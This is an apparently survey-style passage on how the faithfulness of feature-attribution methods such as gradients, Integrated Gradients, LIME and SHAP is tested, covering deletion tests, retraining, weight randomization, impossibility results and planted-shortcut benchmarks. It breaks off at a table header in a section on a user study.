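An input is out-of-distribution if it does not come from the kind of data on which the model was trained. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in test images with a constant value, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed for the task, so the first network must have failed largely because the images were unfamiliar.

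A large drop in the output after deleting highly ranked tokens means little unless deleting random tokens causes a smaller drop. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a model that detects vulnerable code. Deleting the 20% of tokens that the gradient or Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered the model's score by about 72%, while deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. This example is a single piece of code, and a random deletion can happen to remove important tokens, so testers should average over many random deletions.

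Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider the usual objection incomplete. They argue that, for a given trained model, the output clearly changed because the tokens were replaced. The problem is that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's output for an unfamiliar input depends partly on chance factors such as its random initial weights.

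Suppose a BERT model is trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which never appeared in the dictionary. If the model gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, the word's occlusion score is the drop from 0.95 when it is masked. That score is 0.05 if the model gives the mask token 0.90, but 0.85 if it gives the mask token 0.10. The sentiment data doesn't determine which probability the model gives the mask token. So even if masking a token changes a wrong output, the model may not have learned to treat that token as evidence for the wrong label.

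Unfamiliar inputs can also leave the output unchanged when it should change. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input while the model's prediction stayed the same. A reading-comprehension model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short passage, with a confidence of 0.78. When they had reduced the question to the word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. Calculated over only the question's words, the sufficiency of "did" is −0.13, which would normally be an excellent result.

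On this task, the reduced questions averaged 2.27 words. People's F1 score, which measures how well their answers matched the correct ones, fell from 80.58 on the original questions to 31.72 on the reduced ones. Feng and colleagues blame the model's overconfidence, since ordinary training does not teach a model to be unsure about nonsense. After they trained the model to be uncertain about reduced questions, it needed 4.97 words on average to keep its answer, and its accuracy on normal questions did not fall.

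An attribution score that looks wrong can accurately reflect a flaw in the model. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word. The passage named a different practice site for each team, yet the model gave the same answer without "Broncos" in the question. The low score therefore correctly indicated that the model might get a similar question about the other team wrong.

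The way testers remove a token also affects the result. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in five ways and measured the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they used a mask token or hid the token from the model's attention. For BERT on film reviews, replacing the embeddings with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token did. Filling the gaps with likely words often lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method did. New words bring their own meaning and can mislead the model, so this larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that the resulting texts looked strange.

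### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues propose a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They delete the features that an attribution method ranks highest from both the training and test data, train a new model, and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained after random deletions. Retraining ensures that the incomplete test inputs resemble the data the model was trained on. On three image datasets, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and a third basic method did no better than random rankings.

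If accuracy does not fall, either the method chose unimportant features or other features contain the same information. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, address this problem for text by masking tokens in steps of 10%, retraining the model and recomputing the attributions after each step. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should highlight "liked", which the next step can mask. They measure how far the model's performance falls below its performance after random masking, as a percentage of the largest possible gap. A score of zero or less means the method did no better than random masking.

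| Task and model | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST), BiLSTM | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| Film reviews (SST), RoBERTa | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI), BiLSTM | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI), RoBERTa | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Three-fact questions (bAbI-3), BiLSTM | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |
| Three-fact questions (bAbI-3), RoBERTa | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

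Integrated Gradients is the best of these methods for RoBERTa on sentence pairs and the worst for the same kind of model on questions that require three facts. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no general recommendation is possible and that researchers have to measure faithfulness for each combination of model and task. They also found that performance usually fell most when they masked the top 10 or 20% of tokens. The lower part of a profile is probably noisier, so claims that rest on it need more caution.

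A serious drawback of retraining for error analysis is that it produces a different model, which may not make the error the analyst wants to explain. The test therefore evaluates the attribution method on an architecture and a dataset, not on the model that failed. It also requires training many models, which is hard with large models.

### Training the model to accept gaps

Another fix is to train the model on incomplete texts as well as complete ones. Hase and colleagues did this by adding a copy of each training text with most of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points and raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points.

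The modified training also changed whether LIME or Anchors scored better on sentence pairs. Anchors is an attribution method that looks for a set of words that nearly always keeps the prediction the same. With ordinary training, Anchors had the better (lower) sufficiency, at 11.9 percentage points against 20.0 for LIME. With the modified training, LIME did better, at 27.1 against 31.0 for Anchors. The ranking under the standard test therefore depended at least partly on how the model treated texts it had not been prepared for.

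In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) masked a random share of the tokens, from 0 to 100%, in half of each batch of training texts. This training did not reduce RoBERTa's accuracy on complete texts. They also checked whether the model's internal activity on masked texts resembled its activity on familiar ones. Only the models trained this way passed this statistical test consistently, although it can't prove that an input is familiar.

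They then masked the highest-ranked tokens step by step and measured the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for random masking. On film reviews, the area was 51.6 for occlusion, 31.8 for Integrated Gradients and −3.7 for gradient × input. Ignoring the signs of occlusion's scores reduced its area to 16.6. Occlusion may be the most faithful of these methods for such a model, but the comparison favours it because both occlusion and the test mask tokens.

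This approach tests the model that makes the predictions, which retraining cannot do. But someone has to train the model this way before collecting its errors, so an analyst who receives a finished model can't use the test without altering that model. Madsen and colleagues also developed the test for models like RoBERTa, not for models that generate text.

### Do the results hold for wrong predictions?

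In the retraining study, RoBERTa had an F1 score of 94% on film reviews, so errors can have had little effect on the result. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, however, alters only inputs on which the model failed.

In the retraining study, Madsen and colleagues computed attributions for the correct label even when the model predicted another one, because masking the tokens that support a wrong prediction would improve the model's performance and distort their measure. They suspect that other benchmarks do the same without documenting it. An analyst who asks what supported a wrong answer needs attributions for the wrong label, which the study did not test.

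A fair comparison of right and wrong predictions would need attributions for the predicted label in both groups, and normalized faithfulness scores. If a model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.55 and a right one 0.99, the first probability can fall much less, so the attribution for the error could look less faithful even if it were equally good.

### Randomizing the model's weights

Some checks change the model instead of the text. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replace a trained model's weights with random ones and see whether the attributions change. They randomize all the weights at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in a single layer only. A trained model's weights contain what it has learned, so an attribution that stays the same when they are randomized cannot show what the model learned wrongly.

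For a linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so it changes whenever the weights do. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that some methods for images failed a check for this sensitivity to the weights, including guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network. The review also describes a companion check, which trains a second model on the same data with shuffled labels and tests whether the two models' attributions differ.

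Passing a weight-randomization test shows only that the attributions depend on the model's weights. If a method passes, so does a version of it that reverses the sign of every score, because its scores change just as much when the weights are randomized. Yet at least one of the two must be wrong about which tokens supported the error. The change can also be partly noise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier.

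Failing the check is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the data. Guided backpropagation passed when the images were built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. In ordinary images with one main object, a trained network and a random one may produce similar attributions because there is little else to highlight.

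### Faithfulness metrics disagree too

*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares metrics on tabular data and finds that they disagree, which leaves users unsure which explanation is most faithful. Metrics also disagree on text. In Hase and colleagues' experiment on sentence pairs, with ordinary training, Anchors scored better than LIME on sufficiency but clearly worse on comprehensiveness, 55.7 against 82.2.

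In *ERASER*, a method can be better than chance on one of the two metrics and worse on the other. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the gradient had a comprehensiveness of 0.024, compared with 0.000 for random scores. But its sufficiency was 0.031, worse than the 0.005 for random scores. These differences are small, but a paper that reported only one metric would give a different impression of the method.

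Tests with a known answer can also contradict deletion tests. He and colleagues report that, on complex data, every method scored poorly on deletion-style tests, but Integrated Gradients and some others did well on the team's own tests, which follow a model as it gradually learns a planted cue. *TextFocus* (2024), which joins sentences from different classes and checks whether the scores point to the right ones, also ranks Integrated Gradients best overall of six methods. After the special training with masked texts, however, occlusion did much better than Integrated Gradients. These studies use different models and tasks, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a method's success on one metric isn't general evidence that its profiles are faithful.

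### What a score cannot establish by itself

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what anyone can infer from a score without running the model again. They consider questions such as whether the output would rise if a feature increased slightly, or whether the output responds to the feature at all. They prove that, under the following conditions, no rule for reading the answer off the score is guaranteed to do better than guessing:

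- The attribution method is complete: its scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$.
- The method is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.
- The feature can vary around its present value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range that the question is about.
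- The class of possible models is rich enough to include every behaviour in question near the input, combined with simple piecewise linear behaviour further away. Moderately complex neural networks meet this condition.

Two models with one feature each show why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model A's output always equals the feature. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.5 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.75, then falls, passing through 1 at the input. In both models, the output is 1 higher at the input than at the baseline, so a complete method must give the feature a score of 1. Yet a slight increase in the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. The theorem extends this to models with many features. For any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both.

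Formally, let sensitivity be the share of cases in which a rule detects an effect that exists, and specificity the share in which it correctly reports that there is none, each measured on the least favourable model. The theorem says that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The result concerns the worst case, so attributions could still be informative for the models that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

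None of these experiments used text, and the formal proof assumes features that vary continuously, which words do not. The researchers say the result extends to features with more than a few distinct values. The practical warning applies to text either way. Suppose the independent effect of "bad" were −1.5 instead of −2 in the invented model that misreads "not just bad, a disgrace". The word's Shapley value and Integrated Gradients score would both be zero, but deleting it would still lower the model's score from 1.5 to 0.

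An analyst therefore cannot conclude from a positive SHAP or Integrated Gradients score for "handsome" that replacing it with a stronger compliment would make the wrong answer more likely. A score of zero for "but" also does not show that the model ignored the word, or that the word played no part in the error. These conclusions may be true, but the analyst needs other evidence for them.

Attributions can also be unreliable when features carry overlapping information, as words in a sentence often do. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no full ranking of features can be both faithful to every equally good model and the same across them, because these models can rely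 on overlapping features to different degrees. An explanation of one model's error may therefore not hold after retraining, even if the new model is just as accurate.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply when the analyst knows that the model is simple, for example linear. It also does not cover occlusion or LIME, although that does not make them reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient correctly identifies whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change in its input, but replacing one word with another is rarely a small change.

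Despite the theorem, an analyst can still use scores to decide what to test. Bilodeau and colleagues show that running the model on enough altered inputs can answer such questions to any desired accuracy, if there is a known limit on how sharply its output can change. If each random trial has a probability $q$ of revealing an effect, the probability of missing it in $n$ trials is $(1-q)^n$. This can take many runs. In their example with ten features, detecting an effect more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000. A question about one word in one error is usually much narrower, so a few counterfactual edits may be enough.

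## Do attributions find a shortcut planted in the model?

A counterfactual edit can check one score on one text. To learn whether a method is reliable on unchecked errors, researchers need to test it on models where they already know what drives the predictions. Bastings and colleagues create such models by planting a shortcut in the training data, a cue that determines the label. They confirm that the trained model relies on the cue, then check which attribution methods give the cue the highest scores.

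The motivating example is a film-review sentence in which four methods score the word "eastwood" differently. The gradient norm gave it the highest score of any token, gradient × input and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients put it in between. A developer who suspected that BERT had linked certain people's names with a label could not tell from these scores whether it had. If someone had planted the name as a shortcut, the developer would know which scores were right.

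### How the test works

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a kind of shortcut, such as a single token that fixes the label.
2. Copy random texts from a real dataset, insert the shortcut tokens at random positions, and give each copy the label that the shortcut prescribes, whatever the text says. Add the copies to the original data, which makes it 20% larger. Also build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
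3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same architecture on the original data.
4. Check that the model trained on the mixed data relies on the shortcut.
5. Compute attribution profiles for the test texts with every method.
6. Count how often each method ranks the planted tokens at the top.

In the step 4 check, the model trained on the mixed data should label almost every text in the synthetic test set correctly, which shows it has learned the rule. The model trained on the original data should score about 50% on the same texts, which shows that nothing else in them predicts the label. Bastings and colleagues ran the test with BERT and a BiLSTM on SST-2, IMDb and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The models trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7%, and those trained on the original data scored 50%.

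The planted tokens are new to the vocabulary, so the original data contains no counterexamples. Call them N, P and C. The researchers used them in three shortcuts:

- **Single token:** N makes the label negative and P makes it positive.
- **Token in context:** N and P have these effects only if C is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** the label is negative if N comes before P, and positive if P comes before N.

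For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary training texts without changing the label, so the model had to learn the combination. Real shortcuts can also depend on a combination of tokens. Sentiment classifiers trained on IMDb largely ignore the rest of a review that contains "3 out of 10", but "3" on its own is weak evidence of the review's sentiment.

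Two measures compare a profile with the planted tokens. Let $D$ be the set of test texts, $G(x)$ the planted tokens in text $x$, $k$ their number, $T_k(x)$ the method's top-k tokens, and $r_x(i)$ the rank of token $i$. Then

$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|T_k(x) \cap G(x)|}{k}, \qquad \text{mean rank} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\max_{i \in G(x)} r_x(i)$$

Precision is the share of planted tokens that an analyst would find by reading only the top of the profile. Mean rank is how far down the analyst would have to read, on average, to find them all. If a method ranks a text's two planted tokens 1st and 14th, its precision on that text is 0.5 and its rank is 14. If it ranks them 3rd and 4th, its precision is 0 but its rank is only 4.

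The planted label doesn't depend on a review's sentiment, so it contradicts that sentiment in about half of the synthetic film reviews. When the model classifies a positive review as negative because it contains N, it makes the kind of mistake that an error analyst wants to explain. Bastings and colleagues also tried test sets in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results. This is some of the most direct evidence that an attribution method can find the cause of a wrong output when the cause is a simple cue.

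### Which methods found the planted tokens

The table shows the precision of one strong or typical version of each method, as a range across the three datasets. A random ranking scored 0.10 or less on the BiLSTM.

| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
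| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 0.70–0.99 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| BiLSTM, gradient norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| BiLSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| BiLSTM, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.79–0.95 |
| BiLSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

On BERT, the gradient norm found the planted tokens almost every time. Its precision was 0.99 or higher in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. The lowest value, 0.87, was for the token-in-context shortcut on IMDb, where the texts are long. The gradient norm is the simplest of the four methods, but its scores have no sign, so an analyst still has to edit the text to learn which way a suspicious token pushed the prediction.

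The gradient norm did much worse on the BiLSTM. With two planted tokens, its precision was close to 0.5, so on average it ranked only about one of the two at the top. An analyst who saw N highlighted without C could wrongly conclude that N causes errors wherever it appears. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which let information skip layers, make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this.

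Gradient × input had the opposite pattern. It was perfect on the BiLSTM's single-token shortcuts, but on BERT it ranked the decisive token first in only 29% of SST-2 texts. The token's mean rank across all SST-2 texts was 17, which implies a mean of about 23 or 24 in the texts where it wasn't first. SST-2 texts average only 20 tokens before BERT splits words into pieces, so the token was probably near the bottom of those rankings. The same calculation for IMDb gives a mean rank of about 257 in the texts where the token wasn't first.

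Tokens at the bottom of these rankings have the most negative scores. Gradient × input therefore seems to have detected the planted token's influence in many of the texts it got wrong, but scored the token as evidence against the label that the token had in fact produced. In error analysis, this could be worse than missing the token, because the analyst would rule out the real cause. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar problem for features inside a model rather than input tokens. The size of the SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores correlated weakly (0.26 to 0.28) with the effect of changing a feature, but their direction did not correlate significantly with it.

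The planted-token results also differ from those of the retraining test by Madsen and colleagues, in which Integrated Gradients did better than the gradient norm for RoBERTa on film reviews. A planted token decides the output almost alone, whereas many words in an ordinary review each contribute a little, so a method that finds one dominant token well may be worse at ranking many weak ones.

### How much the settings matter

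The name of a method does not fully specify how to compute it, and the unspecified choices can matter as much as the choice of method. These are results for BERT on SST-2:

| Method | Setting | Single token | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Length of the gradient vector | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient | Average of its components | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Integrated Gradients | Zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.31 |
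| Integrated Gradients | Padding-token baseline | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | Mask-token baseline | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients | Mask-token baseline, explaining the probability | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| LIME | 100 altered copies | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1,000 altered copies | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| LIME | 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.77 |

With the zero baseline, Integrated Gradients had exactly the same precision as gradient × input in all nine BERT experiments, so averaging the gradient over 100 or 1,000 points on the path was no better than measuring it once at the input. In general, increasing the number of points from 100 to 1,000 made little difference, so an analyst can't make up for a poor baseline with more computation.

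For LIME, 100 altered copies were too few, especially for longer texts. On the toxicity data, its precision for the single-token shortcut rose from 0.67 with 100 copies to 0.98 with 1,000. Precision also depended on how LIME removed words. For the token-in-context shortcut in SST-2, with 3,000 copies, it was 0.88 when LIME replaced words with the unknown-word token, 0.62 with the mask token and 0.63 when LIME deleted them. Bastings and colleagues think the unknown-word token works better because it appears when BERT is trained on the task, whereas the mask token appears only in BERT's earlier general training. If so, LIME is subject to the same out-of-distribution problem as deletion tests.

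A good result in one setting may therefore not hold in another. Of the three baselines for Integrated Gradients, the padding token had the highest precision on single-token shortcuts (0.79) but the lowest on ordered pairs (0.14). For the BiLSTM on IMDb, the precision of gradient × input fell from 1.00 with a single token to 0.35 with a token in context.

Settings also have a large effect when researchers trace an output to training documents instead of input tokens. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses models fine-tuned on invented facts, so the correct documents are known. Changing the loss used to compute the gradients and counting only the top token scores raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

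Bastings and colleagues computed all their results from one trained checkpoint and one run, so small differences in the tables mean little. They tested only English texts with two possible labels, and their larger model has about 109 million parameters. Their shortcuts are all words or pairs of words, so the results don't cover cues such as sentence structure or the overlap between two sentences. The planted tokens are also artificial and decide the label completely, which probably makes them easier to find than most real causes of error. The test counts only the planted tokens a method finds, so it can't detect when a method highlights a cue that the model ignores.

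### Why an earlier test found so little

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* and got far worse results. In 30% of the SST training examples, they added "dragon" to the positive ones and "lizard" to the negative ones. For a BERT classifier trained on this data, the gradient ranked the added word first in 12.1% of cases and Integrated Gradients in 13.5%.

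Bastings and colleagues blame the researchers' decision to score each token by averaging the components of its gradient. Suppose one token's gradient has components 4 and −4, and another's has 1 and 1. The first token has a much steeper gradient, with a length of 5.7 compared with 1.4, but its average is 0 because the components cancel out. The second token's average is 1, so averaging ranks the less influential token first.

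Pezeshkpour and colleagues preferred the average because it can be positive or negative, and they hoped its sign would show the direction of a token's influence. The average measures how the output would change if every number in the embedding rose by the same small amount. Replacing one word with another never changes the embedding that way, so the sign is weak evidence of whether the word raised or lowered the output.

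Averaging is probably only part of the explanation. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the gradient themselves, the averaged gradient still found the single token in 41% of SST-2 texts, more than three times as often as in the earlier experiment. The experiments also differed in that "dragon" appeared only in reviews that were already positive. Words such as "wonderful" supported the same label, so the model may not have needed "dragon". Pezeshkpour and colleagues do not report checking whether the model relied on the planted words in this experiment, so some of the apparent failures could be faithful attributions.

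They did check whether the model relied on the shortcut in another experiment, which used numerical ratings that reviewers had written into IMDb reviews. Reversing the rating changed 34% of the predictions, and replacing it with the extreme rating for the opposite sentiment changed 38%. The gradient ranked a number from 1 to 10 among the top five tokens in 64% of the reviews, and Integrated Gradients did so in 78%. These results look better partly because the number only had to be in the top five, not first. But changing the rating also left most predictions the same, so a method that often ranked it lower would not necessarily be wrong.

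In a third experiment, which is closer to error analysis, Pezeshkpour and colleagues rewrote harmless tweets to imitate African American English, for example by changing "the" to "da" and "with" to "wit" and adding "yo". A classifier then wrongly labelled 14.2% of them as toxic. Across these errors, Integrated Gradients highlighted "yo", "da", "wit", "gettin" and "me" most, so it largely recovered the words the researchers had changed. Reversing the main changes corrected 84% of the errors.

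The top five tokens from Integrated Gradients revealed one real cause of the errors but missed another, punctuation. Replacing exclamation marks and full stops with semicolons corrected 30% of the errors. The researchers found the punctuation cue with a method for finding influential tokens in the training examples instead of the text being classified.

### Weaker and more natural cues

In practice, a model often relies on a cue only some of the time. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) studied this by training GPT-2, a small language model, on IMDb film reviews with planted actors' names. One actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The names were in 0.3% of the training reviews, yet adding the "negative" actor's name to positive test reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. When the names were in 1% of the training reviews, the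 model misclassified every review containing a name that contradicted its sentiment.

The test of the attribution methods used 1,000 positive reviews. Profiles were computed twice for each review, first with the "negative" actor's name and then with a random name. A good method should give the planted name higher scores than the random one. LIME separated the two better than Integrated Gradients, which agrees with most of the BERT results. The test did not include the gradient norm, the best method for BERT.

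Eshuijs and colleagues also propose their own method. It finds attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, whose output strongly favours one label, then traces that output back to the tokens the heads drew on. The method worked about as well as LIME on one measure of separation and better on another, and it needs one run of the model instead of LIME's 3,000. Contradicting names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points. Switching off the heads reduced this loss to 6 points, so the heads do account for much of the shortcut. However, the researchers tested the method on the same shortcut they had studied to develop it. They also warn that it could highlight a final full stop if the model has gathered information from the whole sentence at that token.

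The planted name changed the prediction in some reviews and not in others. The researchers know which, but they analysed the scores together. Analysing the two groups separately could reveal more about errors, because a faithful method should usually give the name a higher score in the reviews where it caused the error.

He and colleagues planted the sentence "I have watched this movie last year." at the end of IMDb reviews and trained a BiLSTM to give those reviews a chosen label. In one test, they saved the model at several stages of this training and recorded, at each stage, the probability of the planted label and the share of the sentence's tokens that an attribution method ranked among the most important 10%. If the method is faithful, the two should rise together. In a second test, they inserted more and more of the sentence into a review. In a third, without a planted sentence, they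 compared changes in the attributions with changes in the training loss. Averaged over the three tests, the correlation was 0.82 for Integrated Gradients and 0.75 for SmoothGrad.

These correlations don't show that a method finds the planted sentence. If the share of its tokens near the top rose linearly with the probability, but only from 0 to 10%, the correlation would be 1 even though the method missed 90% of the sentence. Precision would expose this failure. The study also ran a separate debugging test of whether a method reveals a known fault, but only on images.

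### A decisive example in the prompt

Planting a cue in the training data of a large language model is expensive, but researchers can put one in the prompt instead. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, gave models ten solved examples followed by a question. Nine examples fit two rules, and only one shows which rule is right. For instance, "aa → aaaa" could mean "add two letters" or "double the letters", but "vvv → vvvvv" can only mean "add two". The researchers added up the token scores in each example and checked whether the decisive example had the highest total, which would happen 10% of the time by chance.

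The six models tested came from the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral families, had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and were fine-tuned on the tasks. Removing one example at a time worked best overall, as expected, because the tasks are built so that the model needs the decisive example. Among the gradient methods, the simple gradient norm often did best and Integrated Gradients did worst, much as on BERT. The gradient methods also tended to do worse on larger models, so a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one. On Gemma-2-2B, Integrated Gradients did better with a baseline of zeros than with one of padding tokens, whereas the padding token had been far better for BERT's single-token shortcut on SST-2.

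Some of the failures may be due to the test rather than the methods. In one task, the answer is either the letter in a fixed position or the letter that differs from the others. Without the decisive example, Gemma-2-2B still answered 98.0% of the questions correctly when the position rule was correct, but 0.5% when the other rule was. It evidently assumed the position rule by default, so the decisive example probably didn't change its answer in about half of the questions. Removing examples one at a time ranked the decisive example first in 56.0% of the questions, and many of the other rankings could still be faithful to the model.

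The model's overall accuracy without the cue would not reveal this on its own, because 98.0% and 0.5% average to about 49%, which looks like guessing. Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem in the test sets where the shortcut points to one label and the rest of the text points to the other. Default rules do not explain everything, though. On two other tasks, Gemma-2-2B had similarly mild preferences for one rule, yet removing examples found the decisive example 92.2% of the time on one task and 51.1% on the other.

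Attributions did much worse when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Ye and colleagues tested this with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on the adding-or-doubling task. The four methods ranked the decisive example first among the ten between 8.9% and 14.9% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance. Token removal assigned 82% of the total score to the model's own reasoning. That reasoning had probably determined which rule to use before the model wrote its answer, so the examples had little direct effect on the answer. An analyst looking for the decisive example would do better to compute attributions for the reasoning step that first determines the rule.

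The researchers also excluded every question that a model answered incorrectly. Their results therefore show how well attributions trace a large model's successful inferences, but not whether attributions can find an example that led the model to a wrong answer.

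## Can people use attributions to find a fault they do not know about?

In the tests with planted shortcuts, the researchers knew which tokens to look for. Similarly, an analyst who already suspects a cue can collect texts that contain it, check its attribution score and remove it. Error analysis is often harder, because the analyst has many wrong outputs but no suspected cue, and hopes to find the cause by reading the attribution profiles. A method that can confirm a suspected cue may still fail here, because the analyst has to recognise the fault among everything else the method highlights.

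### Planted faults in image classifiers

The most direct test of this difference used only images. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. To create faulty models, they added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They called a model faulty if adding the signal to images of other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to the class trained with the signal. In a sound model, none of the three signals did this more than 10% of the time.

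They then compared attribution maps with a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag, as ranges over the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients:

| Question | Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the method confirm a known signal? | Faulty model on tagged images, and the tag alone | 0.65–0.67 | 0.47–0.51 | 0.71–0.79 |
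| Does it raise false alarms? | Sound model on tagged images, and the tag alone | 0.46–0.56 | 0.41–0.48 | 0.73–0.77 |
| Does it raise false alarms? | Sound and faulty models, both on tagged images | 0.51–0.55 | 0.45–0.47 | 0.59–0.68 |
| Could it reveal an unknown signal? | Sound and faulty models, both on untagged images | 0.32–0.39 across hands and knees | see left | 0.39–0.42 |

The first row should be high and the others low. On the hand X-rays, the faulty models' maps matched the tag fairly well, so someone who already suspected the tag could have found support in them. But the sound models' maps also resembled the tag, although those models did not rely on it. On the dog photographs, the sound models' maps matched the tag about as well as the faulty models' maps did, and slightly better with the plain gradient (0.76 against 0.71). An analyst who saw a highlighted tag could not have told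 whether the model was faulty.

Guided backpropagation, the fourth method, matched the tag best in the faulty models (0.76 to 0.88), but it also scored high in the sound ones (0.61 to 0.81). All four methods did badly on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew where the blur was. The faulty models' maps had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.35 with the correct region.

Some of the false alarms may be partly faithful. A tag can shift a model's score without changing its prediction, and the researchers judged whether a model was sound only by changed predictions. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a similar case in which researchers planted coughs in speech recordings. The explanations located the coughs well for the faulty model (an average AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance), but they also gave a cough some weight for a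 model trained on the original recordings. The paper suggests that the cough affected this model's scores somewhat because its training data probably contained very few coughs.

Another possible cause is that a tag stands out. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that attributions for images follow what is visually prominent more than what is informative for the task. If so, a test with a conspicuous planted object can make a method look better than it is.

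The comparison on untagged images is harder to interpret. The sound and faulty models' maps did differ, as their similarity was mostly weak on the scale Adebayo and colleagues use. They still conclude from this comparison that the methods would not reveal an unknown tag or stripe. The difference would not help an analyst who has no sound model for comparison. It may also have little to do with the tag, since two sound models from different training runs could produce different maps too. Comparing sound models with one another would show how much of the difference is due to the tag.

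### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals.

Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps and others saw one of two different kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as pictures containing a hospital tag. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. A control condition showed only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings:

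| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
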